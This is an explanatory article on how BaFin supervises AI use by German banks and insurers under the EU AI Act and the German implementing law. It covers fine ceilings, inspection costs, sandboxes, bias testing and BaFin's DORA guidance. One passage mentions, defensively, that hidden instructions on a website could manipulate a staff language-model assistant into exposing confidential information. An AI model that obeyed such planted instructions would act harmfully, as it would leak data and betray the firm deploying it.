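Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for the most serious breaches at a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year. For most companies, the higher of the two applies. The bank's failure to test for bias breaches a provider's duties for high-risk AI systems, for which the cap is €15 million or 3% of turnover. With a turnover of €2 billion, the bank could be fined up to €60 million by BaFin.

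For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies. These are firms with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small online lender with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 for the same breach, compared with €15 million under the ordinary rule. The Digital Omnibus is meant to extend the Act's relief for small firms to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", where appropriate.

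| Breach | Legal ceiling | Bank, €2 billion turnover | Small lender, €20 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €1.4 million |
| High-risk duties under Articles 16 and 26; transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €600,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €200,000 |
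| Further breaches under § 15 KI-MIG | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |

These are maximum amounts. BaFin must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the bank acted intentionally or negligently.

The last row comes from German law. Article 99 requires member states to penalise other breaches of the Act, and § 15 sets fines of up to €50,000 for them. These breaches include failing to carry out the fundamental-rights impact assessment, to notify the authority of its result, or to give an affected person the explanation that Article 86 requires. In the hypothetical case, the maximum fine for the untested model is 1,200 times the maximum for the missing explanation.

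Even the smaller fine may be difficult to impose. Section 15(1), which covers the impact assessment, applies to both intentional and negligent breaches, but § 15(2), which covers the missing explanation, does not mention negligence. German law punishes negligent regulatory offences only where a statute expressly says so, so a bank that merely overlooked the applicant's request for an explanation would probably escape a fine.

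§ 15 also refers to the AI Act in its version of 13 June 2024. The Digital Omnibus has since changed the rules on the impact assessment, so a firm could argue that the German fine does not cover the amended duty.

BaFin imposes both kinds of fine itself. For the EU fines, § 16 of the KI-MIG sets aside the usual German rule that a company is liable only if someone in a leading position committed the offence or neglected their supervisory duties. BaFin can therefore presumably fine a bank without identifying a responsible manager. If the bank contests the fine, the public prosecutor may drop the proceedings only with BaFin's consent.

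§ 17(2) exempts public bodies from all these fines, and the exemption might cover public-law savings banks. The KI-MIG takes its definition of a public body from German data protection law, which treats many public enterprises as private when they compete in the market. But § 17(2) does not refer to that rule. If savings banks were exempt, BaFin could still order them to correct or switch off a system, but it could not fine them for a breach for which it could fine a private competitor.

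### Who pays for the checks

Article 4 of the implementing law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes the inspected firm pay for on-site and remote inspections. The firm must also reimburse BaFin for outside helpers and for measures BaFin takes because the firm has not corrected a breach. The wording ties the inspection charge to the inspection rather than its result, so the firm would apparently have to pay even if BaFin found nothing wrong.

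The remaining costs go into the levy that finances BaFin and are divided between the insurance sector and the banking and other financial services sector. Firms that do not use AI would also contribute through this levy. The Bundesnetzagentur's additional costs come from the federal budget, so taxpayers pay for the supervision of, for example, a car maker's recruitment software.

The German government estimated that BaFin's market surveillance would cost about €2.1 million a year, plus €161,000 to set up. The yearly figure assumes about 31,300 working hours, or roughly 20 full-time staff. That is slightly more than the 28,500 hours estimated for market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, which covers many more sectors. The government called its estimates uncertain. It expected no compliance costs for business, reasoning that firms' duties come from the EU regulation, but financial firms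 will still pay for BaFin's work through the charges and the levy.

### Trying out a system before release

Under § 14, a bank that wants to test a new scoring tool on real applicants before putting it into service must first submit a test plan to BaFin. If BaFin does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. This protects firms from delays by BaFin, but a test could start without BaFin having examined the plan.

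The conditions in Article 60 of the AI Act apply in any case. Among other things, the applicants must give informed consent, and the bank must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once by the same length. BaFin can inspect the test without notice.

A regulatory sandbox offers closer supervision by letting a provider develop and test a system for a limited time with guidance from an authority. § 13 requires the Bundesnetzagentur to run at least one sandbox and to work with other authorities whose responsibilities are affected, which would include BaFin for a credit scorer. BaFin may set up its own but does not have to. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith do not risk fines under the AI Act, but they remain liable for damage they cause to others.

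### What BaFin can already do

§ 11 also covers systems that are not high-risk, so BaFin can already demand documents, carry out inspections and issue immediately effective orders to enforce the bans and the transparency duties. If a lender used AI to exploit customers' financial distress and push them into seriously harmful loans, this could be a prohibited practice, and BaFin could stop it and impose a fine from the highest tier. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) lists two new bans as applicable from 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images and will rarely matter to banks.

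The transparency duties are more relevant to everyday business. A bank risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if its chatbot does not make clear that customers are talking to a machine. According to COBALT (2026), the Commission has published guidelines to help firms meet these duties. The duty to support staff's AI literacy also already applies, but neither the tiers of Article 99 nor § 15 provides a fine for neglecting it.

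BaFin cannot use its special rights to training data and source code, or impose fines for breaching the high-risk rules, until those rules apply in December 2027. If the bank had rejected the applicant in December 2026, BaFin could not have used the AI Act's high-risk rules to demand a bias test. It would have had to use its existing powers under financial law, which the KI-MIG leaves intact, and the applicant would have had to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

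## How BaFin prepared and what it has done since July 2026

BaFin took a position on discrimination by algorithms well before the KI-MIG, using financial law alone. In June 2021 it published *Big data and artificial intelligence*, a set of principles for financial firms that let algorithms make or prepare decisions. The principles covered both the development and the use of algorithms. BaFin expected management to take responsibility, firms to prevent bias and people to stay involved in decisions. In its announcement of 15 June 2021, BaFin said it aimed to promote responsible use and make the risks easier to control. The AI Act now has binding rules on most of these points for high-risk systems, so the principles are mainly of historical interest.

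In *Digitalisation*, a chapter of its 2024 risk report, BaFin noted that the decisions of many AI models are somewhat opaque, and wanted firms to use AI models only where they can avoid this opacity. That condition would be hard for many complex models to meet.

### The 2024 article on bias

*AI at banks and insurers* (Albers, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues, 2024), written by four members of BaFin's banking and insurance supervision, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Giving an older customer worse terms because of age is direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a group. For example, a decision based on income systematically disadvantages women, because they earn less than men on average, but it is lawful if there is an objective justification.

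In the article, Albers and colleagues are sceptical about measuring fairness with a single figure, because the common measures can contradict each other. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, but only 60 of 100 in another. A perfectly accurate model approves 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, so it fails a test that requires equal approval rates. To pass, the bank would have to reject people who would repay or lend to people who would not. Albers and colleagues also warn that software for explaining complex models can overlook a protected characteristic even when the model bases its decision on it.

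They advise choosing a simple model, such as logistic regression, where the results are comparable, because people can understand it and find bias in it more easily. However, logistic regression may not count as AI under the AI Act, so a bank that follows this advice might have no duty under the Act to look for bias.

Albers and colleagues welcomed the specific rules on minimising bias in Article 10 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take measures against them. But Albers and colleagues also maintained that BaFin can already act against unjustified discrimination under § 25a of the Banking Act and § 23 of the Insurance Supervision Act, which both require a proper business organisation. This route is indirect because BaFin would presumably have to show that a firm's controls were inadequate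 and not just that its model was unfair, but it is BaFin's main route against a biased credit model until December 2027.

### The guidance of December 2025

BaFin's most detailed document on AI, the *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (18 December 2025), deals with other dangers, namely system failures, data leaks and attacks. It explains how firms can apply DORA to AI. It is meant for firms that must follow DORA's full rules on IT risk management, especially banks and larger insurers. It does not offer the separate analysis that small firms under DORA's simplified regime need.

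The guidance is not binding, and BaFin states that the document neither sets supervisory expectations nor gives an authoritative interpretation of DORA. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra is nonetheless titled *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*. The confusion is understandable because the guidance mixes voluntary good practice with duties that DORA already imposes. For example, a firm can ignore BaFin's suggestion to write an AI strategy, but its management body must still take ultimate responsibility for IT risk.

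BaFin's guidance uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system but covers only the system's hardware and software. It expressly excludes the mathematical method, the data used for that method and the validation of the model. The guidance covers a system's life cycle from data to shutdown, and the table compares it with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| Stage | Measures in BaFin's guidance | What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems |
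|---|---|---|
| Data and training | Use trustworthy sources, record the origin of the data, protect them from manipulation | Representative data and checks for bias |
| Development and testing | Document algorithms and parameters, keep track of versions, test the code, simulate attacks | Conformity assessment, instructions for deployers |
| Operation | Log decisions, watch for unusual behaviour, prepare for outages | Competent human oversight, fundamental-rights impact assessment |
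| Incidents | Report major IT incidents | Report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights without any IT failure |
| Shutdown | Delete models irretrievably, disable old versions | Keep the technical documentation for ten years after release |

The overlap is greatest in documentation, logging and cybersecurity. A bank that has followed the guidance will have much of the evidence BaFin would request about a credit scorer. It will also have an inventory of its AI systems, including their training data and software libraries, which it needs to identify the high-risk ones.

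That inventory can be hard to complete. BaFin warns that ordinary software may call an external AI model through a programming interface and so become an AI system without anyone planning it. Employees outside the IT department can now write complex applications with AI assistants, and DORA's rules on development and testing apply to those applications too.

Large language models are harder to test because they have no single purpose. BaFin says testers can examine the probabilities with which the model produces particular text, or ask it questions and have a person or a second model judge the answers. A supplier may also change its model without notice, which can make earlier tests worthless. In a high-risk system, the bank would then have to assess whether the change was a substantial modification under the AI Act.

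BaFin recommends that, before signing a cloud contract, firms settle how they could export their models and data if they changed supplier. If the service supports a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the firm and BaFin the right to inspect the cloud provider. BaFin can therefore examine a supplier's IT security under DORA even if the Bundesnetzagentur oversees the same supplier under the AI Act.

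The guidance ends with a case study of a language-model assistant that helps staff write texts, e-mails and presentations. The assistant might show employees confidential information they have no right to see, or hidden instructions on a website might manipulate it. BaFin suggests measures such as strict access rights, logs of all queries and human review of security-critical answers. It mentions hallucinations, meaning convincing but false statements by the model, only as a problem that is not directly an IT risk.

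The same limit applies to data. DORA protects the integrity of data but, as BaFin acknowledges, has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as completeness or representativeness. Albers and colleagues give the example of training data that contains no data on single women. Such a dataset could be secure under DORA and still lead to unfair decisions about them.

### Whether existing supervision is a good basis

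BaFin intends to align its market surveillance closely with its ongoing prudential supervision, according to *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026), an article by the German IT security firm usd. The banking associations had made a similar argument before the law was passed. In a letter on the government's bill, BVR's *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, they pointed out that BaFin already understands how banks manage their risks.

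BaFin has some support from two European authorities. In November 2025 the European Banking Authority published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions but expected firms to need some effort to combine the two. This supports joint supervision in lending, but it does not mean that complying with banking law is enough to satisfy the AI Act. In August 2025 the European insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI governance that derives requirements for fairness, data governance and human oversight from existing insurance law. The opinion covers only AI that is neither prohibited nor high-risk, so it helps BaFin more with systems such as claims handling than with life and health insurance pricing.

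Joint supervision would save firms from explaining the same model twice, but BaFin's supervisors might carry over their habit of judging credit-scoring models mainly by their accuracy.

### The plan of July 2026

BaFin was already preparing for the role in its 2026 risk report, which PwC Legal's *BaFin Publishes Its 2026 Risks In Focus* (2026) covered in February, before parliament had passed the bill. On 29 July, the day the KI-MIG took effect, BaFin announced that it was starting work. Its president, Mark Branson, promised everyone "fair access to financial services" and said that AI must not lead to discrimination, Sims reported for Reuters. Branson also insisted that humans be able to intervene in decisions and reverse them, according to usd.

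Jens Obermöller, who heads BaFin's department for cyber risks and technology, described BaFin's plan in an interview on its website. Retail Banker International reported that BaFin will review a sample of AI applications that many firms use in particularly relevant areas. According to Starling Insights' *BaFin Begins Monitoring Firms' Use of AI* (2026), BaFin starts with transparency, prohibited practices and measures to promote AI literacy, and adds high-risk systems in December 2027.

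Some press reports blurred this order by listing credit assessments alongside chatbots, as if BaFin were already checking both in the same way. They also described one banned practice as collecting and evaluating sensitive data in ways that could unfairly disadvantage people. This presumably refers to social scoring, which unjustifiably disadvantages people because of their behaviour or personal characteristics. Ordinary credit scoring is not banned. Branson's promise on discrimination thus goes further than BaFin can yet enforce under the AI Act.

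Obermöller advised firms to use the time until December 2027 to understand how data and models interact in their decisions and set up formal processes and data governance. He expects fines to be the exception if firms talk to BaFin early and cooperate. He also announced support for regulatory sandboxes and tests under real conditions.

Much of that early contact may take place in the AI Roundtable, which has existed since 2023. According to Fiedler, its participants are representatives of the financial industry, the Bundesbank, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Bundesnetzagentur. Fiedler does not list consumer organisations, so BaFin would need other ways to learn how AI decisions affect customers.

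### Whether a sample is enough

Obermöller justified the sampling by saying that the AI Act mandates "not supervision; it is monitoring". The German interview uses *Überwachung* for "monitoring", as in *Marktüberwachung*, the German term for market surveillance. The legal point is sound, because the EU's general market-surveillance regulation requires checks on an adequate scale and lets authorities choose them according to risk. The AI Act does not require BaFin to approve or inspect every system.

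The Act does not tell BaFin to concentrate on widely used applications, but BaFin has chosen to. The advantage is that a defect in a common system can harm many people. The drawback is that a small online lender's home-made scoring tool might never enter the sample, even if it treats the lender's few thousand applicants badly. These applicants may already have been rejected elsewhere, so they would have few alternatives.

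Complaints can fill only part of this gap. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the model treated others, and a customer who believes a chatbot is human has no reason to complain that the bank failed to disclose it. BaFin can easily find undisclosed chatbots by writing to them under an assumed identity, but a biased credit model is much harder to detect from outside.

BaFin's position will improve in December 2027, when it starts to receive the results of fundamental-rights impact assessments. These will cover both rare and common systems, and BaFin could use them to add a few randomly chosen systems to each sample. They will not cover older systems that the transitional rule exempts.

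When many banks use the same tool, they have often bought it from one supplier. The Bundesnetzagentur usually oversees such suppliers, so concentrating on common applications will make BaFin depend more on that agency.

### Staff, inspections and the first months

The government's estimate of roughly 20 full-time staff helps explain why BaFin relies on samples. BaFin can add outside specialists at the inspected firm's expense. The pension association aba opposed this charge in its 2025 entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Prüfzuständigkeite für Verstöße gegen die KI-Verordnung vorrangig bei Aufsichtsbehörden ansiedeln*, but parliament kept the charge.

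BaFin presented its new division for targeted inspections as a response to cyber risks, which fall under DORA. The KI-MIG was not yet law when Reuters' *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026) reported the division's creation on 12 May. Banks and regulators were worried at the time about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Branson warned that such models quickly find weaknesses in new and old IT systems and will exploit them ever faster. The division's inspectors could later help with AI Act cases, but BaFin does not appear to have given them that task.

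As of 5 December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of BaFin issuing an order or fine under the AI Act, or running a sandbox. BaFin may have made enquiries, which its duty of secrecy would normally keep confidential. Little enforcement would be unsurprising after four months in which only the bans, the transparency duties and the softened literacy duty applied.

Firms' own preparations seem uneven. IT Finanzmagazin's *BaFin prüft Banken-KI* (2026), a trade article of 29 October, concludes that many companies lack both a solid basis and a suitable strategy for meeting BaFin's requirements. Its headline advised against putting any AI system into operation without an inventory, a risk class and an audit trail (a record that lets others reconstruct what the system did).
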